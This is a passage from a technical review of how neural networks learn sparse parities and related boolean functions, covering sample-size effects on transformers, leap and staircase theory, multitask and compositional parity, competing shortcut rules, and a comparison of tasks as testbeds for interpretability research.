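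A known k-parity needs an effective width of order k, regardless of n, since a network can compute it from the sum of the relevant bits. Finding an unknown one requires an initial effective width of order

Dᵏ⁻¹·τ²,

where D is their symbol for n and τ is the largest error in any gradient entry. For n = 50 and k = 4, this is 1,250 if τ = 0.1 and 12.5 if τ = 0.01, leaving out constants and logarithms. So a network may need hundreds of distinct neurons to find a function that five can represent.

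The bound follows because each statistical query can detect at most 1/τ² candidates. If R independent functions describe the hidden neurons, their gradients amount to roughly R·n independent queries, one per function and input bit, which together can detect about R·n/τ² candidates. There are on the order of nᵏ candidates, so R must be at least of order nᵏ⁻¹·τ² to cover them all. If neurons that differ only in the signs of their weights count separately, the proof gives a weaker bound, nᵏ⁻²·τ².

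As in the statistical query model, an adversary chooses the error in each gradient entry, up to τ. The bound also requires hidden weights to stay unchanged when all reported gradients are zero. Without this condition, a learner could move its weights at random until some neuron had a detectable signal. Weight decay also violates the condition, because it shrinks the weights even when the gradient is zero. The theorem therefore does not strictly apply to most of the training runs described so far, although shrinking alone gives no information about S.

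A larger effective width can also delay generalization when the training sample is fixed. If the effective width is well below the number of examples, the outgoing weights can fit random-looking labels only by becoming very large. If it is above that number, they may fit the sample easily before the hidden neurons have changed much, leaving little error to drive further learning. Singh and colleagues suggest that this explains their results on (10,3)-parity. Among their fastest runs, a larger effective width kept shortening the time to fit the training set, but beyond a certain point it lengthened the time to generalize. Runs with stronger weight decay generalized sooner.

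Edelman and colleagues found no such disadvantage when they added neurons. But Singh and colleagues changed effective width by scaling the starting weights, and they measured the time to generalization instead of the share of successful runs. An experiment that varies the number of neurons and the scale of their starting weights separately could show which of the two delays generalization.

### More examples can slow a transformer

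Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared perceptrons and transformers on parities in which half of the input bits are relevant (k = n/2). These tasks are not sparse, but at these small sizes they have about as many candidate sets as common sparse tasks. A (16,8)-parity has 12,870 and a (50,3)-parity has 19,600. The larger k weakens the gradient signal and makes the learned mechanism bigger.

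The perceptron had three layers with 320 neurons in each hidden layer. The transformer had three blocks and about 35 times as many parameters. It received each bit as a separate symbol in a sequence. Both trained for up to 10,000 steps with batches of 256, and Paren averaged at least five runs per setting.

The perceptron improved steadily with more data. It reliably learned parities of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000. The transformer did best with 8,000 examples and then got worse:

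| Examples | Passes per example | (16,8): training | (16,8): test | (18,9): training | (18,9): test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 1,067 | 99.7% | 90.2% | 99.3% | 53.7% |
| 8,000 | 320 | 99.9% | 100% | 88.9% | 75.7% |
| 24,000 | 107 | 97.7% | 99.6% | 59.4% | 54.9% |
| 80,000 | 32 | 68.4% | 73.6% | 50.6% | 50.1% |
| Fresh batches | – | 50.0% | 50.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

In the columns for (18,9)-parity, the transformer fails in two ways with nearly the same test accuracy. With 2,400 examples it overfits, and with 80,000 it does not fit its training set. A single parity run usually ends near 50% or near 100%, so an intermediate average such as 75.7% probably combines runs that succeeded with runs that failed.

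Paren concludes that more varied data slow the transformer's training, so a smaller training set can be better when the number of steps is limited. With 100,000 steps instead of 10,000, the transformer learned (18,9)-parity perfectly from 80,000 examples. Barak and colleagues successfully trained transformers on fresh batches, but with at most four relevant bits and up to ten times as many steps.

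Paren also reports a slowdown when the number of steps grows in proportion to the sample size, so that every example appears about 320 times. On (22,11)-parity, training accuracy was 90.4% with 24,000 examples and 77.1% with 240,000, despite ten times as many steps. This evidence is weaker because a network can raise its training accuracy by memorizing, and 24,000 labels are easier to memorize than 240,000. Test accuracy was higher with the larger sample (70.2% versus 59.7%).

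The results for (12,6)-parity cast doubt on variety as the cause. Twelve bits have only 4,096 possible inputs, and a random sample of 24,000 examples contains nearly all of them, so more data adds almost no new inputs. Yet the transformer's test accuracy fell from 100% with 24,000 examples to 97.5% with 80,000 and 49.9% with fresh batches. One difference is that a fixed sample contains some inputs more often than others, and this imbalance is repeated on every pass. Paren cites Liu and colleagues (2026), who attribute faster training on small data sets to sampling biases of this kind. An experimenter could test this by training one model on all 4,096 inputs in equal numbers and another on the same inputs with the uneven frequencies of a random sample.

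Paren hypothesizes that attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines positions in its input, can find the relevant bits quickly if the gradients contain little noise, and that varied data add noise. The study does not measure the gradients.

If repetition helps, training could start with a small subset and add the rest later. Paren tried this with 80,000 examples, using only a tenth of them for the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the training steps. Using the subset for 90% of the steps worked best.

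### Noise and unequal comparisons

In a second set of experiments, Paren made the parity disagree with the label on up to 40% of the training examples and tested the networks on clean data. The transformer lost less accuracy than the perceptron as the noise increased, but it lost more as the parity became longer. The perceptron often memorized the noisy labels.

The training settings could account for some of this difference. The transformer used weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off part of the network's activity during training), which both discourage memorization, while the perceptron used neither. The two networks also had different learning rates and very different sizes. Paren chose the sizes so that both networks succeeded on some parities and failed on others in the same range, and does not present the results as showing which architecture is better. These differences matter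 less for the effect of sample size on the transformer, because that comparison involves only the transformer. The effect also persisted when the transformer was trained at the perceptron's learning rate.

In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared how transformers and LSTMs learn when the input bits are noisy. LSTMs are networks that read a sequence one element at a time and update an internal memory. On a selection of sparse parities and majority functions, the transformers found the function that predicts clean data correctly, while the LSTMs failed even with modest noise. But the transformers usually failed on random functions of k bits.

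Parity is a favourable case for this kind of test because the best predictor for noisy data is also the right rule for clean data. If noise flips each input bit with probability ¼, the parity of three noisy bits still matches the true label 56% of the time, and no other rule does better. With an AND of three bits, however, even when all three noisy bits are true, the chance that all three clean bits are true is only 42%, so a network that fits the noisy data as well as possible would always predict "false".

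Peters and colleagues describe this pattern in terms of sensitivity, the average number of input bits that each change the output when flipped. For random functions, the best predictor on noisy data typically has lower sensitivity than the true function, and transformers already tend towards low-sensitivity functions. Success on noisy parity is therefore poor evidence that an architecture handles noise well in general.

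### What a single attention head can learn

An attention head computes a weighted average over input positions. If it gives equal weight to the k relevant positions and none to the others, it outputs the average of the relevant bits, and a small network can compute the parity from that average. According to Paren's summary, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2025) prove that a single head can efficiently identify the relevant bits, but a perceptron with the same number of parameters cannot.

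Paren's perceptrons nevertheless learned more efficiently than the transformer. The smallest perceptron, with about 2,000 parameters, learned parities of up to 18 bits from fresh data, while a transformer with about 40,000 parameters had difficulty with 8 bits. This result need not conflict with the theorem, because the theorem describes how requirements grow with the size of the problem, and its proof covers a setting very different from a full transformer trained for 10,000 steps.

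Results about a single attention head also depend on the feedback it receives. *Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* (2025) considers ANDs and ORs in which the number of relevant bits grows in proportion to n. If training also supplies the correct intermediate results, one gradient step finds the relevant bits. The paper proves that no polynomial-time method can train the same head from only inputs and final labels.

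The starting weights can matter just as much in deep networks. *Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?* (2018) describes a network whose weights started at a hand-built tree of XOR gates plus random noise. Training restored the parity when there was a little noise but failed when there was more, although the architecture and the data were the same.

### Reporting and choosing a setting

Learnability is therefore a property of the task, network, data and training budget together. Paren's transformer either learned or failed to learn (12,6)-parity in 10,000 steps, depending only on how the examples were drawn. A claim that a network cannot learn some boolean function should include the sample size, starting weights, optimizer, number of steps and number of runs. Five failures in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as high as 45%, while 50 failures in 50 runs lower that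 limit to about 6%.

An experimenter who wants late generalization can start with Merrill and colleagues' setting of 1,000 examples of (40,3)-parity. A much smaller sample should cause lasting overfitting, and a much larger one should shorten the delay, but the gaps in Edelman and colleagues' grid are a reason to test several sizes. On the same small sample, one network can learn while another that differs only in width fails.

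The best network for studying how a mechanism forms is the narrowest one that still learns reliably from ordinary starting weights. At n = 50 and k = 3, a sparsely initialized network of width 100,000 starts with about 245 neurons that already combine two of the three relevant bits, so training mainly has to select and complete them.

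## Sparse parity compared with other boolean functions

A single sparse parity leaves out much of what makes larger networks hard to understand. It has no useful partial solutions, since a network that has found two of three relevant bits still does no better than chance. It offers little opportunity to reuse intermediate results, because the product x₁x₂ can be a step towards x₁x₂x₃ but has no other use in the task. There is only one feature to represent, so features never have to share neurons, as the ANDs did in the networks that Adler and colleagues examined. The inputs are independent, uniformly random bits, whereas neighbouring pixels in an image or words in a text partly predict one another.

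Many of the exact results about parity depend on its having a single nonzero Fourier coefficient and on the input bits being independent. With one nonzero coefficient, the gradient on each weight is a single Fourier coefficient of the function that switches the neuron on and off. For an AND of three bits, each gradient entry is a weighted sum of eight such coefficients, and the sum changes as soon as the network has fitted part of the function. Independent inputs make different parities exactly uncorrelated, so one can prove a lower bound by counting the candidate sets of bits.

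This is a good defence of using parity to study how training gets started, but a weaker defence of using it to test reverse-engineering methods, because a network with only one feature does not test whether a method can separate features from each other.

### Learning in small pieces

The difficulty of learning long parities suggests a general condition for what gradient descent can learn. According to this argument, training assembles an algorithm from pieces, and each piece must be simple enough to find without extraordinary luck and must lower the loss once found. Long parities fail this condition because computing the parity of only some of the relevant bits does not lower the loss, and finding all of them at once is far too unlikely.

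Two parts of this argument have been proved: parities are orthogonal, and noisy gradient descent fails on random long parities. Gaussian elimination can learn parities efficiently even where this kind of training fails.

The claim that every algorithm a network learns has a path of this kind is a conjecture. The proof for parity relies on orthogonal functions, and nobody has an equally convenient set of functions for describing what a language model computes. A second conjecture is that networks trained on realistic data often learn less efficient algorithms than the best available, because the best ones cannot be reached in small steps. If the first conjecture is right, it should help interpretability, since researchers could explain a mechanism as a series of small additions to simpler mechanisms.

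Short parities complicate the argument, because networks learn them even though no parity on fewer bits lowers the loss. The pieces in this case are small increases in the weights on the relevant bits. For the neuron described earlier, with 51 inputs, all weights at 1 and two relevant bits, raising both relevant weights by a small amount ε raises the average of the label times the neuron's output by about 0.11ε. This small improvement is available from the first step. But if any small change in the weights counts as a piece, the condition excludes almost nothing, because gradient descent normally lowers the loss a little at each step. Making predictions from the argument requires a measure of how much a network has to find at once.

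### Leap and staircase functions

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two functions of the same three bits:

x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

The second function, called a staircase, takes the values −3, −1, 1 and 3, so the network predicts a number instead of a label. Any method that only reweights fixed features needs on the order of n³ examples to learn either function.

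A neural network can learn the staircase one bit at a time. The term x₁ gives the first bit a correlation of 1 with the target, which is easy to detect. A ReLU neuron that has learned a positive weight on x₁ and has no other weights is active only when x₁ = +1. On those inputs the target equals 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃, so the gradient has size ½ on x₂ and is zero on x₃ and all the irrelevant bits. Once the neuron also has a weight on x₂ and a small negative bias, it works like the lucky neurons in the previous section, with a gradient of size ¼ on x₃.

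For the parity x₁x₂x₃, the same neuron with a weight on x₁ alone has a gradient of zero on every bit. If it had weights on both x₁ and x₂, its gradient on x₃ would be ¼, as it is for the staircase, but no gradient of that size moves it toward those weights.

The leap of a function measures this difference. To find it:

1. List every set of bits on which the function has a nonzero Fourier coefficient.
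2. Put the sets in some order and count how many new bits each one adds to those before it.
3. Note the largest of these counts.
4. Choose the order that makes this largest count as small as possible. The result is the leap.

The staircase has a leap of 1, and the parity has a leap of 3. The function x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 2, because its second term adds two new bits at once. A term can also combine bits from several earlier terms, so x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has a leap of only 1.

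### What is proved about training time

In 2022, Abbe and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can learn a function from a number of examples proportional to n only if the function has a leap of 1. The theorem assumes that the number of relevant bits is fixed, the network is wide, and SGD takes small steps and uses each example once. In this regime, each starting weight shrinks to zero as n grows. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, the gradient for the weight on x₂ is then proportional to the weight on x₃, and vice versa, so both weights stay at zero.

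A leap of 1 is also nearly sufficient. For any set of terms with a leap of 1, the network can learn almost every choice of coefficients. However, the proof uses a setup far from ordinary practice, training one layer at a time with a polynomial activation function of degree 2^(8P), where P is the number of relevant bits. For three relevant bits, the degree is about 17 million. Proofs for simple staircases need much weaker assumptions.

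The word "almost" is needed because there are exceptions, such as x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄, which does not change if we swap both x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄. In the limit that the theorem describes, every neuron therefore has equal weights on x₁ and x₂, and on x₃ and x₄. As a result, the network's output has the same coefficient on x₁x₃, which is in the target, as on x₂x₃, which is not.

The 2023 sequel by the same researchers extends the idea to larger leaps. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, conjecture that online SGD with one example per step takes about n^(leap − 1) steps, or about n steps if the leap is 1. These estimates leave out constants and logarithms and again assume a fixed number of relevant bits. For four relevant bits they give:

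| Target | Leap | Steps of online SGD (conjectured) | Examples for fixed features (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | n³ | n⁴ |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 2 | n | n⁴ |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1 | n | n⁴ |

By this estimate, functions with leaps of 1 and 2 differ by at most logarithmic factors, so the boundary in the 2022 theorem matters less in practice than it might seem. The conjecture also has an exception for special coefficients. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that about n^(leap/2) examples are enough when training makes repeated passes over a fixed sample.

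They prove the upper bound only for Gaussian inputs, certain families of functions, and a two-layer network trained one layer at a time with limits on the size of the weights. For boolean inputs, they prove that algorithms using only noisy correlations with the target need at least on the order of n^leap queries. This lower bound does not strictly apply to online SGD, which sees individual examples. For ordinary networks on boolean inputs, the relation between leap and training time is therefore supported by this partial theory and by experiments.

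In one such experiment, a network of 300 neurons learned from inputs of 100 bits. The target was the sum of x₁ and the parities of the first 5, 9 and 14 bits, so the leaps, or the numbers of new bits in successive terms, were 1, 4, 4 and 5. The error fell in steps, with a plateau before the network learned each new term. There are about 4.4 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 14 bits out of 100, but the network never had to find more than five new bits at once.

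Leap measures how hard it is to find the relevant bits, but building the function from them can also be hard. Abbe and colleagues give the example of a target that sums the relevant bits, each with a different weight, and adds a parity of many of them. Its leap is 1 because the single-bit terms reveal all the relevant bits, but an ordinary network may still have trouble expressing the parity.

### AND, majority and random circuits

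An AND of k bits is true when all of them are +1. With true as +1 and false as −1, its Fourier coefficient on every nonempty set of relevant bits is 2^(1−k), so its leap is 1. Each bit's correlation with the label is ¼ for k = 3 and 1/512 for k = 10. At k = 10, detecting the correlation takes about 260,000 examples, and a network that always predicts "false" is right 99.9% of the time. The leap does not reflect this difficulty because it does not depend on the size of the nonzero coefficients.

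Majority also has a leap of 1, and its correlations with single bits shrink much more slowly as k grows. Both functions have equal coefficients on all single bits, so a theorem about almost every choice of coefficients does not necessarily cover them. But the kind of symmetry that prevents networks from learning x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ should not be an obstacle here, because although it forces each neuron to treat all relevant bits alike, the correct answer depends only on their sum.

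Any circuit built only from ANDs and ORs has a leap of 1. Changing an input from false to true never changes such a circuit's output from true to false. Every input that affects the output therefore correlates positively with it, so a learner can find the inputs one at a time. A larger leap requires negation, as in an XOR gate.

Random truth tables are a simple model of small circuits with arbitrary gates. There are 256 boolean functions of three bits, and sorting them by their Fourier coefficients gives:

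| Leap | Number of functions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Always true, always false |
| 1 | 214 | AND, OR, majority |
| 2 | 38 | x₁x₂, "all three bits are equal" |
| 3 | 2 | x₁x₂x₃ and its negation |

About 84% of these functions have a leap of 1, and only parity and its negation have a leap of 3. Parity is therefore a poor guide to how difficult a typical small function is for gradient descent. Random functions of more bits are also easy to start learning. With ten relevant bits, a typical coefficient is about 0.03 in size, which is large enough to detect with a few thousand examples. The network must then represent a table of 1,024 unrelated entries, so the learned mechanism may be large but uninteresting.

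Qiu and colleagues turn a staircase into a classification task by using the sign of the sum as the label. For three bits, the label is x₁ when x₃ = −1 and x₁x₂ when x₃ = +1. It agrees with x₁ on three quarters of all inputs, and its leap is still 1. This version is useful as a testbed because accuracy rises as the network learns each part of the rule.

### Many parities in one network

Multitask sparse parity gives a network many features to learn at once. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* to study why the average loss of large networks falls smoothly as they grow, while particular abilities appear suddenly. The input consists of random task bits, as in ordinary sparse parity, and control bits, exactly one of which is on. That control bit specifies which subset of the task bits determines the label.

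Their main experiments used 500 subtasks, each a parity of three out of 100 task bits. Subtask i occurred with probability proportional to 1/i^1.4, so a batch of 20,000 examples had about 6,900 from the most common subtask and about one from the rarest. They trained two-layer ReLU networks of 10 to 500 neurons with the Adam optimizer for 200,000 steps.

As in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, the loss on each subtask dropped sharply, but the drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly. The network tended to learn common subtasks first, and the average loss followed an approximate power law in the number of parameters, training steps or examples. The theory behind the experiment treats each subtask as either learned or not learned, so a larger network learns more subtasks.

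The exponents of these power laws fit the simple predictions less well. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) measured them for several settings of Adam. The exponents changed with the settings and did not precisely match the predictions under any of them. With the best-performing settings, they tended to fall between the predictions of two models.

The task encourages a network to share neurons among subtasks. A ReLU network needs at least three hidden neurons to compute a parity of three bits, so a network of 500 neurons that learned more than 166 subtasks would have to use some neurons for more than one. The subtasks also share inputs, with each task bit belonging to 15 of them on average. A reverse-engineering method therefore has to separate features, but the experimenter still knows the correct subset of bits for every subtask.

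It also keeps much of the simplicity of a single parity. Only one control bit is on at a time, so two subtasks never apply to the same input and their functions are uncorrelated. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) uses this to measure each skill separately, by the correlation between the network's output and that skill's function. The drawback is that no subtask builds on another. In the language models that Michaud and colleagues examined, by contrast, the loss on most individual words improved at several model sizes, which suggests that predicting a word usually draws on more than one skill.

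### Parities that build on one another

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, added dependence between the subtasks. In compositional multitask sparse parity, several control bits can be on at once, and the label is the parity of all the task bits in the corresponding subtasks. The subtasks share no task bits. An input is called atomic if one control bit is on and composite if several are.

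In the main experiment, four atomic subtasks each used four of 64 task bits. The composite task, with all four control bits on, was therefore a parity of 16 bits. Networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons trained on equal shares of the four atomic tasks and the composite one. Of 40 runs, 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples, most of them within 200 million. When the training data contained only the composite task, none of 40 runs learned it within two billion examples, even though this data included five times as many composite examples.

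The leap explains the difference in difficulty, but only by analogy, because the theory of leaps assumes that the bits are independent coin flips, and the control bits are not. On its own, the composite task requires the network to find 16 bits at once, out of about 5 × 10¹⁴ possible sets. When the data also includes the atomic tasks, the network can find four bits at a time, out of about 635,000 possible sets, and the composite task then adds no new bits.

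Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer computes the four atomic parities and the second combines them. Networks with two hidden layers learned the composite task much faster than networks with one, and somewhat more reliably (27 runs against 19). But the atomic tasks also helped networks with one hidden layer, which had no later layer to combine the results. The atomic tasks presumably helped these networks by revealing the relevant bits. Swapping the activations that represent one atomic parity, as suggested earlier for x₁x₂, would test directly whether the network reuses that parity in the composite task.

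A second experiment tested whether different skills occupy different neurons. The networks learned two separate families of tasks, each with three atomic parities of three bits and their composite. The researchers then pruned the neurons that mattered least for one composite task, removing as many as they could while a little more training still restored performance on it. The pruned network could often recover some performance on the other family's composite task too, so the two skills were partly entangled. How entangled they were depended strongly on the random seed. Extra training with a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero made the skills easier to separate.

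Even here, the composite rule is a longer parity. Any split of the 16 bits into four groups of four gives the same label, so the composite task alone does not determine what the intermediate results should be. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* avoids this by combining its small parities with NAND gates. The grouping matters for NAND. If a is false and c is true, NAND(a, NAND(b, c)) is true and NAND(NAND(a, b), c) is false, whatever b is. So moving a parity to a different place in the hierarchy generally changes the rule.

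NAND also provides a partial signal, because its output has a correlation of size ½ with each of its two inputs when these are balanced and independent. Combining two parities of three bits with an XOR gives a parity of six bits, which has a leap of 6, while combining them with a NAND gives a function with a leap of only 3. For n = 50, this reduces the number of candidate sets from about 15.9 million to 19,600. Replacing some XORs with NANDs is therefore a practical way to enlarge the mechanism without making the search much harder.

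### Two features competing for one label

Qiu and colleagues studied how two known rules compete inside one network. The label is the true parity, and a simpler, misleading parity agrees with it on a fraction λ of the inputs. They examined the weights of two-layer networks at λ = 0.9, with a misleading parity of four bits and a true parity of ten. Almost all the neurons that had learned the misleading parity kept their large weights on its bits, while other neurons gradually developed large weights on the bits of the true parity.

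Part of the delay in learning the true rule comes from a weaker gradient. Once the network has learned the misleading parity as well as it can, it is fairly confident on the inputs where the two rules agree, so those inputs contribute little to the gradient. If the rest of the network still outputs about zero, the gradient for the true rule works out to 4λ(1 − λ) times its normal size, which is 36% at λ = 0.9 and 4% at λ = 0.99.

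The misleading rule can remain in the network even after the true rule determines its answers. To check, the researchers retrained only the output layer to predict the misleading parity. With λ around 0.6, the misleading parity faded, but with a high λ, the retrained layer still predicted it well late in training, even with regularization. This is probably because the network's confidence in the true rule never reaches 100%, so a rule that is right 90% of the time still lowers the loss slightly. Measuring only the network's accuracy would miss the leftover rule, which makes this a useful test for reverse-engineering methods.

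The same study shows that testing only on parities can make a method seem more reliable than it is. Some methods for removing shortcuts train a first network briefly, on the assumption that it will learn only the shortcut, and use its mistakes to find the examples where the shortcut fails. This worked on the two parities because the network learned the simpler one well before the other. On thresholded staircases of 7 and 14 bits, the network learned parts of both rules at the same time, and the overlap between the selected examples and the correct ones stayed below 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match.

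Qiu and colleagues also found that learning curves on image datasets with built-in shortcuts resembled those on their boolean tasks. They note an important simplification in the boolean tasks, where the two rules use separate bits. In real data, a shortcut and the correct rule may depend on the same features.

### Hidden variables behind clustered inputs

The inputs can have structure too. In *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features*, Cornacchia and Massoulié (2026) let the label depend on a few hidden bits that the network doesn't receive as input. Each hidden bit has a cluster of observed features that are noisy copies of it. In the simplest version, each feature copies its hidden bit but is flipped with probability δ.

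They prove that a two-layer network can learn any function of the hidden bits from a number of examples that grows only as (log n)², where n is the number of observed features. The theorem assumes a fixed number N of hidden bits, a strong enough signal in every cluster, a polynomial activation function, and two-stage training with a single gradient step on the hidden layer. The network's width grows like 2ᴺ.

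In experiments with ordinary SGD, networks of 1,000 ReLU neurons were trained to predict the product of three hidden bits, using fresh batches of 64 examples and five runs per setting. With δ = 0.2, the number of examples needed stayed roughly constant once n was large enough. With n fixed at 300, that number rose as δ approached ½, where the features carry no information.

Extra features make this task easier instead of hiding the relevant bits. With 300 features in three equal clusters, the average of the 100 features in a cluster is 0.6 times the hidden bit, with a standard error of 0.08, so the network can recover each hidden bit almost without error. All three clusters are relevant in this experiment, so the network has no irrelevant ones to rule out. Adding clusters that do not affect the label would bring back the search that makes ordinary sparse parity hard.

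The correct inputs are no longer unique. The product of one feature from each cluster correlates at about 0.22 with the label, and there are a million such products. Two networks could use different features and be equally correct, so an experimenter should look for the hidden bits in the network's activations rather than for one particular set S in its weights.

Cornacchia and Massoulié also trained a network to identify three cell types from gene activity, using data from about 12,000 cells in which many genes vary together. With inputs of 200 or more genes, the number of genes barely affected accuracy for a given number of training cells. This supports their model of the inputs, but it is weak evidence about parity because the cell types are already well separated in the data.

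### Transfer to tabular data

Edelman and colleagues asked whether design choices that help on sparse parity also help on real data. They used 16 classification tasks with numerical features from a benchmark that compares neural networks with decision-tree methods, which often do better on tabular data. These tasks share three properties with sparse parity. Each feature has its own meaning, which would be lost if the features were mixed together. Many of the features are uninformative. And the correct answer can change abruptly with a small change in the input.

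Edelman and colleagues varied the width of the networks, how many inputs each neuron starts with nonzero weights on, and the size of the training set. Wider networks were almost always better, as on parity. Starting each neuron with nonzero weights on only a few inputs helped in some cases, especially when the training set was a small fraction of its original size. On some tasks, their best networks did better than tuned random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They call these experiments preliminary.

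The results support using parity to generate ideas for training networks on tabular data. They do not show that the data contain parities, or that width helps for the same reason it does on parity. Wide networks could generalize better on tabular data without containing any lucky neurons. One could test the explanation for sparse starting weights by replacing the columns of a table with random mixtures of them. If sparse weights help because they pick out individual columns, the advantage should disappear. The experiments also measure only accuracy, so they are not evidence that a reverse-engineering method that works on parity will work on networks trained on real data.

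### Comparing the tasks

The table below compares the tasks for a designer who wants one that a network can learn and that still leaves a mechanism to discover. The mechanism column lists hand-written designs, since even a small trained network usually fits many descriptions. An AND, for example, needs just one ReLU neuron, 2·ReLU(x₁ + … + xₖ − k + 1) − 1, so there is little to discover. Training-time entries that mention a leap assume uniform inputs.

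| Task | Learnability | Partial signal | Possible mechanisms | Reuse of intermediate results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of k bits | Leap k; feasible only for small k | None | Several from k = 3: matching patterns, counting, mixtures | Possible in deep networks, never required |
| AND of k bits | Leap 1, but true cases become rare | Every bit, weak for large k | One neuron is enough | None needed |
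| Majority of k bits | Leap 1 | Every bit | Counting or matching patterns | None needed |
| Random function of k bits | Usually leap 1, but the table has 2ᵏ entries | Usually most bits | Mainly a lookup table | Little to reuse |
| Staircase | Leap 1 | Each term in turn | Building term by term, or a lookup table | Encouraged, since each term extends the last |
| Multitask parity | Common subtasks first | Between subtasks, none within one | Several per subtask, with separate or shared neurons | Not required |
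| Compositional parity | 27 of 40 runs with atomic tasks, 0 of 40 without | From the atomic tasks | Combining atomic parities, or counting all the bits | Encouraged, not required |
| NAND of two k-bit parities | Leap k instead of 2k | Each of the two parities | Computing both parities first, or matching patterns | Intermediate results are part of the rule |
| Two competing parities | True rule learned late | From the misleading parity | Separate groups of neurons for the two rules | None needed |
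| Parity of hidden bits | Number of examples almost independent of n | None from single features | Many, since features in a cluster are interchangeable | Estimates of the hidden bits |
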